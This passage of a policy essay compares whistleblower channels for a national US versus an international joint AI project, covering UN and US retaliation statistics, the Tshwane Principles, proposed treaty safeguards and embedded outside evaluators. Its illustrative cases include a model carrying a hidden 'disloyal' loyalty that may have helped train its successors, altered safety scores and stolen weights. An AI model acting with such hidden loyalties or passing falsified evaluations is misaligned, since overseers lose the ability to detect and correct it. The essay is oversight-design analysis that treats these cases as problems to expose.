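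A longer time horizon doesn't directly measure danger either, and delay does different damage in each case. In case A, the unsafe model doesn't get worse while the complaint waits, but people keep using it, and managers can eventually say the problem is moot because they have replaced it. Delay does the most damage in case B, because the disloyal model may have helped to train the next one or two. In case C, the stolen copy of the weights is most valuable on the day of the theft and falls behind as the project advances, so the thief has gained most of the advantage before a slow channel produces anything.

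### Why the success rates cannot settle it

The one win in 190 at the US agencies and the 7% at the UN organisations measure different things, so they don't show that the UN protects its staff about 13 times as well.

The first problem in calculating how often the UN confirms retaliation is choosing the denominator. The UN Ethics Office confirmed five cases in 2025. It also handled 278 requests for service about retaliation that year, according to a breakdown by the United Nations (2026), though the office's yearly figures give 284. The five confirmed cases equal about 2% of the 278 requests, 10% of the 49 initial reviews the office completed, and half of the ten investigation reports it received.

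UN agencies also differ in what they count as a request. The UN refugee agency counted 75 requests under its retaliation policy in 2024, of which 66 were for advice and nine were formal claims (UNHCR, 2025). UNFPA, the UN's population agency, counted 11 formal requests in 2025 and listed eight requests for advice separately. The two agencies had similar numbers of formal claims, but comparing the 75 with the 11 would make retaliation seem far more common at the refugee agency.

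This may also explain some of the more alarming figures. UnHerd reports that the Government Accountability Project found that more than 95% of whistleblowers' complaints to the Ethics Office are never investigated. Between 2021 and 2025, about 83% of the claims the office reviewed failed at the first stage. If every enquiry counts as a complaint, about 96% never reached an investigation. The Government Accountability Project's figure covers earlier years, so this doesn't show how the group calculated it, but it does show that counting enquiries as complaints can easily produce a number that high.

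A fairer comparison would count only the complaints that were investigated. US inspectors general found for the employee in one of 61, and UN investigations confirmed retaliation in 20 of 62. The gap is still very wide, partly because the UN's *prima facie* stage removes the weakest claims before any investigation. The 62 UN cases also came from organisations with different rules. According to Third World Network, the UN's own inspectors found that policies varied in whom they covered and how they handled claims, often because organisations had written them as "ad hoc responses" to well-known cases.

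The success rate also depends on who complains. Employees who expect to lose may not file a complaint. If nobody trusts the system, the few who come forward could be those with overwhelming evidence, which would push the success rate up, or those who have already lost their jobs and have little left to risk, which could push it down. The American review panels see a narrower set of claims, because the Intelligence Community Inspector General accepts requests only after the agency's own process has ended. Employees whose agency has put things right have no reason to request a review, so the panels mostly see claims that an earlier reviewer rejected.

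Many outcomes also stay secret. US offices often publish a ruling without reasons, and the UN tells complainants in confidence whether it disciplined the person who retaliated. If a manager quietly restores someone's job to end a dispute, the case may never appear as a success. Ganz and Koch recommend that authorities publish anonymised figures on how many complaints they receive, how these end and how long they take. Even good figures of that kind would mostly describe whether whistleblowers were protected, and a whistleblower can win her job back while the altered test scores stay in the file.

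The remaining evidence weakly suggests that the UN recognises retaliation more often. This fits the UN's stricter burden of proof, but it can't show which setting would expose more misconduct.

### The case for the US setting

Supporters of a national project can point to Congress, which has powers over an American agency that no parliament has over an international body. Congress can refuse to fund a project, summon its managers and subpoena their records. Members of both parties on the intelligence committees can see classified material because of their office, and have cleared staff to help them. The engineer can also reach them through a legal procedure with deadlines, so she doesn't need a diplomatic contact like the one Anders Kompass had.

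The opposition matters most here, because its members gain from exposing the government's failures. If the senior minority member of either intelligence committee requests a report of an investigation by the intelligence community's inspector general, the Director must by law submit it to the committees. The President's party therefore can't keep the report from the opposition by declining to ask for it.

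But this only works once there is an investigation to ask about. Before that, the accused official may be able to hold up the complaint, as the Gabbard case showed. The minority also usually cannot compel anyone to produce the underlying documents, because a committee's subpoenas normally need the support of its chair or a majority. Warner and Himes, for instance, could publish a letter about the intelligence report behind that complaint, but they could not force Gabbard's office to hand over the report.

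A majority can do far more, but has less reason to when the President belongs to its party. The outcome of cases B and C could therefore depend on the last election. An engineer who discovered a hidden loyalty under a divided government would have a powerful ally in at least one chamber. If the President's party controlled both chambers, the same engineer, with the same evidence and under the same statute, might have only sympathetic listeners in the minority, and secrecy rules would limit what they could tell voters.

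### The case for the international setting

In an international project, no single government could stop a complaint by ignoring it. If one member state ignored the engineer, another might listen, and its rivalry with the first would give it a reason to act. Each would have its own scientists to check her logs. France acted on the notes from Kompass within days, after UN managers had done very little for weeks. Governments also have some influence through funding. The United States has made part of its contribution to the UN depend on how well the UN protects whistleblowers.

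Having several possible audiences would be especially valuable in case C. A US engineer who reports her own government has to find someone within that government who will oppose it, while an engineer in an international project can look for a government that the misconduct has harmed. The international engineer also doesn't face prison by default for choosing the wrong audience, as long as her evidence isn't a state secret.

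The rules don't make these governments easy to reach, though, because the governments are outside the normal channels. She would have to meet the conditions for an outside report and might learn only afterwards that she had failed. The body's immunity would keep national courts out. Within the body, the chief executive would have a large say in any case against his own staff, and the UN's record on this is poor. The UN Appeals Tribunal's (2025) judgment in Emma Reilly's case recounts that an outside reviewer of the Ethics Office's decisions made recommendations in March 2020, which the UN's head of management refused to carry out, partly because the reviewer had "exceeded his mandate". Later that year the Ethics Office's director warned of at least an appearance of a conflict of interest if OIOS investigated Reilly's claim. The Ethics Office has to follow such a reviewer's recommendations,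 but evidently the managers who would have to carry them out felt free to refuse.

Member states may also prefer to stay silent. A small country that depends on the project for access to advanced AI would hesitate to accuse the partner that runs the data centres. In a design like Forethought's, where the United States makes the day-to-day decisions, many governments may take part but few could risk a dispute with it. Another government that learned of the altered scores could keep quiet in return for better access, and nobody outside would hear of the deal.

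Rivalry can also make it dangerous to report to a government. The government could use the logs from a biological-weapons test to learn how to get the same help from its own models, and evidence of a stolen model might include details of how to steal the next one. The engineer would have to consider a government's other motives more carefully if it was eager to hear the report.

### If the international body holds state secrets

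The argument for the international setting relies heavily on the logs being confidential rather than classified, and they may not stay that way. Harris and Harris found that many of their contacts in AI companies had come to see AI primarily as a national security technology. Governments that pooled their best models and chips would probably insist on classifying the weights, the security arrangements and at least some of the test results.

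The engineer would then lose much of what made the international body attractive. She could no longer show the logs to an outside biologist, even if the organisation's own rules allowed it, and giving them to the wrong member state could be a crime. An investigator or tribunal judge without the right clearance couldn't read them either. The body would also keep its immunity, so she would still be unable to challenge a dismissal in a national court.

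She wouldn't necessarily gain the American route to Congress in return. If the engineer were an international civil servant from Japan, section 3033 wouldn't cover her, because she wouldn't work for a US intelligence agency. An American colleague on loan from the National Security Agency might still be able to use the procedure. But the main category of urgent concern requires an intelligence activity "of the Federal Government", and a lawyer for the Director could argue that a project belonging to several governments isn't one. Both might hold proof that the scores were false, but hardly anyone would be cleared to read it, and no inspector general or legislature would be clearly entitled to receive it.

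## Could a joint AI project be given better channels than the UN has?

The founders of a joint AI project could avoid many of these problems, because they would write its treaty before it had any staff or secrets. Five provisions would probably help the engineer most:

- cleared oversight officials in every member state who may lawfully receive reports
- binding outside arbitration of retaliation claims
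- an investigator whom the member states, and not the project's head, appoint and remove
- automatic transmission of a complaint after a fixed number of days
- a guarantee that staff on loan from a government keep their protection at home

### Two standards for disclosing secrets

The founders could borrow from two non-binding international standards. Twenty-two organisations and academic centres helped draft the *Global Principles on National Security and the Right to Information* (2013), known as the Tshwane Principles. David Kaye, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, endorsed them in *Promotion and protection of the right to freedom of opinion and expression* (Kaye, 2015) and wrote that international organisations should follow the same rules as states.

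Under the Tshwane Principles, a report can qualify for protection even if the information is classified. The official needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information tends to show wrongdoing in one of several categories, including dangers to public health and safety, but she doesn't have to prove it. She may go to an independent oversight body without telling her managers first.

The test for telling the public is stricter. The law should protect her from retaliation and prosecution only if she meets all three of these conditions:

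- She has one of four grounds for going public. Either she already reported the matter and got no effective investigation or no reasonable outcome in time, or she reasonably believed that reporting it carried a significant risk of retaliation, witness interference or lost evidence, or no suitable body existed, or the matter posed a serious and imminent danger to life, health, safety or the environment.
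- She disclosed only as much as was reasonably necessary to bring the wrongdoing to light.
- She reasonably believed that the public interest in disclosure outweighed any harm to the public interest.

If she fails this test and the government prosecutes her, she should still be able to argue in court that the disclosure did more good than harm.

Kaye adopts the last two conditions and puts more of the burden on the government, which would have to show "a real and identifiable risk of significant harm" to a legitimate security interest, and that this harm outweighed the public interest. He would reserve prosecution for exceptional cases, and would require the government to prove that the defendant intended harm and to let her see the classified material she needs for her defence.

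Under these standards, the engineer might deserve protection even if she gave the altered scores to a newspaper, provided she left out anything that would help someone build a weapon. US law offers her no such defence, and governments that want a secret project are unlikely to write one into its treaty. They might more easily accept both standards' recommendations for reports that stay secret.

### Cleared officials in every member state

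Each member would name one or two officials cleared to see the project's information, and the treaty would list them as lawful recipients. The engineer could write to any of them, including those from other countries, without meeting the UN's conditions for an outside report. Anders Kompass got the Bangui allegations to France through a diplomat he happened to know.

Several countries already let whistleblowers report to someone outside their employer without going public. Kaye names Belgium, Ireland, New Zealand, South Korea and the United Kingdom, and notes that Ghana's law lists nearly 20 kinds of recipient. The closest international precedent is probably the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council, where watchdogs from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand compare their methods. They do not take complaints from each other's agencies, so the AI treaty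 would go well beyond this arrangement.

The central objection is that every new recipient is another person whom a spy could recruit. Suppose each official had a 1% chance per year of being compromised, independently of the others. With two officials in each of ten member states, the chance that at least one is compromised in a given year would be about 18% (1 − 0.99^20). The 1% is invented, but for small risks the total grows almost in proportion to the number of officials. Even an official whom no spy had recruited might pass test results to a laboratory in their own country. The country with the best models would have the most to lose, and might refuse to join, or join but keep its most advanced work in a national programme that these rules don't cover.

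Vetting would help somewhat. The Tshwane Principles let legislatures require it for overseers, preferably by an institution the overseers don't oversee, and call for penalties for overseers who leak. Limiting what the officials can see would work better. They could read complaints in a secure room at the project, without taking copies, and they would never need the model's weights. Many of the project's engineers would already work with far more sensitive material, so 20 readers of complaints would add little to the risk of theft. This argument is weaker for complaints about poor security, since even a one-page description of a security flaw is useful to a thief.

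The founders could also send each complaint to officials in only three member states, chosen at random from those not accused in it. With one official in each, the risk in the example falls to about 3%. But a powerful member could pressure three governments more easily than ten.

### Binding outside arbitration

If the project retaliated, the engineer could take her claim to arbitrators who do not work for it. Their ruling would bind the project. If they ordered the project to reinstate her, it could not pay her compensation instead, as the UN usually can. The treaty would also have to waive the project's immunity so that a national court could enforce the ruling.

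The UN already accepts binding arbitration of unresolved disputes in its standard contracts with suppliers and consultants, who are not staff. Dozens of other organisations have accepted the rulings of an outside employment court, the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization.

Arbitration can also work against employees. It usually happens in private, and an employer with many cases learns which arbitrators suit it. The Tshwane Principles would void any pre-dispute arbitration agreement that limits a whistleblower's rights. The engineer should therefore be free to choose arbitration once she has a claim, and should keep her right to go to a tribunal.

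Secrecy makes this harder because arbitrators would need clearance to read her logs, and a project that could refuse clearance would in effect choose its own judges. A standing panel that the member states cleared in advance would avoid this problem. Governments would still resist any ruling that readmitted someone the security office called a risk, so this provision may be the hardest of the five to negotiate.

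### An investigator who answers to the members

A council of member states would appoint the investigator for a single term and set the budget. Only the council could remove the investigator, for stated reasons and by a large majority. An engineer could then report the project's head to someone whose job didn't depend on the person accused. It isn't clear that UN staff can do this if they accuse the Secretary-General.

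The UN partly protects the head of OIOS from the Secretary-General, who needs the General Assembly's approval to appoint or remove that person. The head of OIOS still compromised her office's independence in the Kompass case. Secure tenure helps investigators who want to act independently, but it doesn't guarantee that every investigator will.

The Global Fund, which finances programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, has an inspector general who reports to its board instead of its executive director. In 2012 the board dismissed the inspector general, John Parsons, citing unsatisfactory performance. Whether or not the dismissal was justified, it shows a risk of this design, which is that governments able to remove an investigator may do so when an inquiry embarrasses them. They could also leave the post empty by failing to agree on a successor. The treaty could deny every member a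 veto and let a deputy take over automatically, but a country that supplied most of the money and chips would probably insist on one.

The investigator would also need some power to act. Kaye argued that internal channels lack credibility as long as managers must implement the results. An investigator who could order the project to preserve its logs and repeat a test would have settled most of the engineer's case within weeks.

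### Automatic transmission

The engineer would file her complaint in a secure system that records the date and keeps a copy of the relevant logs. Unless she withdrew the complaint, the system would release it to the cleared officials after a fixed period, such as 14 days, along with anything the investigator had found by then. The transfer would not need anyone's approval, so an official could not block it by failing to answer.

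Existing deadlines are less effective. A US complaint stalls if the Director of National Intelligence misses the deadline for forwarding it. The Senate's proposed deadline for security direction would do more, because an employee who received no reply by then could approach Congress. The UN's six-month rule also treats silence as permission, but six months is much too long to wait in AI. In 14 days, by contrast, AI time horizons would grow only about 9% at their current pace.

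An automatic deadline would send on malicious complaints along with good ones. Foreign officials would see some colleagues' names before anyone had checked the facts, and a careless report might spread dangerous technical details. The system could mark every complaint as unverified and send only a summary, keeping the evidence in the secure room. Some innocent people would still be harmed, and the founders would have to weigh that against months of delay. The volume might be manageable, since US employees file few urgent-concern complaints, though an easier channel would attract more.

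### Home-country protection for staff on loan

Suppose the engineer is on loan from her government and reports something that embarrasses it. Her home agency could cancel her clearance or give her a dead-end post when she returns. Under this provision, every member would change its own law so that a report the project's rules allow also counts as a protected disclosure at home. For an American, the change would also settle whether the US rules cover a project belonging to several governments.

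There seems to be no full precedent. US law gives federal employees who transfer to an international organisation a right, within time limits, to return to their old job or a similar one. This right doesn't clearly protect them from reprisal for what they reported while they were away.

The guarantee could raise concerns about divided loyalty, because international civil servants may not take instructions from any government and colleagues might distrust someone who relies on one for protection. This seems manageable, since a legal right is not an instruction. A bigger problem is that the guarantee protects people least when their home government is the wrongdoer, and protects them little in countries with weak laws or courts. The treaty could set a minimum standard for all members and offer a permanent post to anyone who could not safely go home, provided the host country agreed to let that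 person stay.

### Can member states enforce such rules?

The main evidence that they can is a US law about money. In January 2014 Congress ordered the State Department to withhold 15% of US funding from the UN or any UN agency until the Secretary of State certified that it followed best practices on whistleblowers, according to Fox News' *New US law could cost UN millions of dollars*. James Wasserstrom, whose own retaliation case against the UN was then still before its judges, had campaigned for the law. It set five standards:

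- protection for internal reports and lawful public ones
- suitable burdens of proof
- suitable time limits for reporting retaliation
- access to independent adjudicators, including external arbitration
- results that eliminate the effects of proven retaliation

The UN still falls short on at least the last two, because it offers staff no external arbitration and can usually pay them compensation instead of giving them their jobs back.

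The sums are large enough to matter. Schaefer (2026) told Congress that the United States provided 30.5% of all government contributions to the UN system in 2024. Its assessed contributions, which are mandatory, came to $3.2 billion, 15% of which is about $480 million.

The State Department seems to have been reluctant to withhold money, though how often it has done so is uncertain. Before 2014 it avoided controversy by staying silent about the UN's failings instead of formally refusing to certify compliance, according to *State Department now required to certify UN whistleblower program*. Three years after the law passed, the Heritage Foundation (2017), a conservative think tank, was still urging the government to withhold funds from organisations with inadequate protection.

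Whether the condition applies to current funds depends on the text of the latest spending act. Congress put it in an annual act, so it has to be repeated for later years' money. Representative Bryan Steil, for example, proposed adding a 15% condition to a later House bill.

The UN replaced its policy in January 2017, but it also had a new Secretary-General and was facing criticism over Kompass, so the money may not have been decisive. There is no sign that results have improved much since. Kaye counted 403 inquiries to the Ethics Office from 2006 to 2014, of which 15 (3.7%) led to a *prima facie* finding and four (1%) to confirmed retaliation. From 2021 to 2025 the shares were 4.1% and 1.5%, though the office may have counted inquiries differently in the two periods.

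In an AI project, too, the richest member would have most of the financial leverage. The United States could use it to defend a whistleblower or to cut funding for an investigator looking into American misconduct. Writing the five provisions into the founding treaty, before anyone knows whom they will embarrass, seems safer than relying on a large funder to demand them later.

### Outside evaluators inside the project

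AI companies have recently begun to let outsiders work in their offices, which could supplement these channels. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give a team from METR, an AI evaluation non-profit, employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions.

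Redactions can remove much of the evidence behind a report's conclusions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let the evaluators share their main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

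In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would assess its models and safeguards: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which don't allow redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about how much access Apollo had, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

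An evaluator with the raw logs could have caught the altered scores without the engineer's help, or confirmed her account within days. But reporting them to an evaluator under OpenAI's arrangement would be dangerous for her. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

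A joint project could give evaluators better terms by letting them speak to any employee in confidence and making it lawful for employees to bring them complaints. It could also take the final decision on redactions away from the project's managers. Under the Tshwane Principles, an institution may review an oversight body's report and object to classified material in it, but the oversight body decides what to publish. Member states would probably not give a private non-profit that power over state secrets, though they might give it to the investigator they had appointed.

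### Which provisions could a US project adopt?

Automatic transmission of complaints would be the easiest feature to copy. Congress could require every urgent-concern complaint to go to the intelligence committees after a fixed number of days, which would go further than the deadline the Senate is considering. It could also let cleared outside arbitrators decide reprisal claims, including those about security clearances. *Egan* does not rule this out, though Congress would have to change the 2014 law that keeps clearance cases out of court.

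It would be harder to create an investigator whom the President could not remove. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress may not keep the power to remove an official who carries out the laws. Congress could instead give the job to the Government Accountability Office, whose head it can remove. That office could investigate and report, but it could not order the project to repeat a test.

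The guarantee for staff on loan would suit a national project that borrowed engineers from AI companies. Congress could let those engineers keep the right to sue that they had as company employees, which they would otherwise lose when they began intelligence work.

Sending complaints to cleared officials in foreign capitals would defeat the purpose of a national project. The nearest domestic equivalent would be to send each complaint to the senior members of both parties on the intelligence committees at the same time, so that the President's party could not receive it alone.
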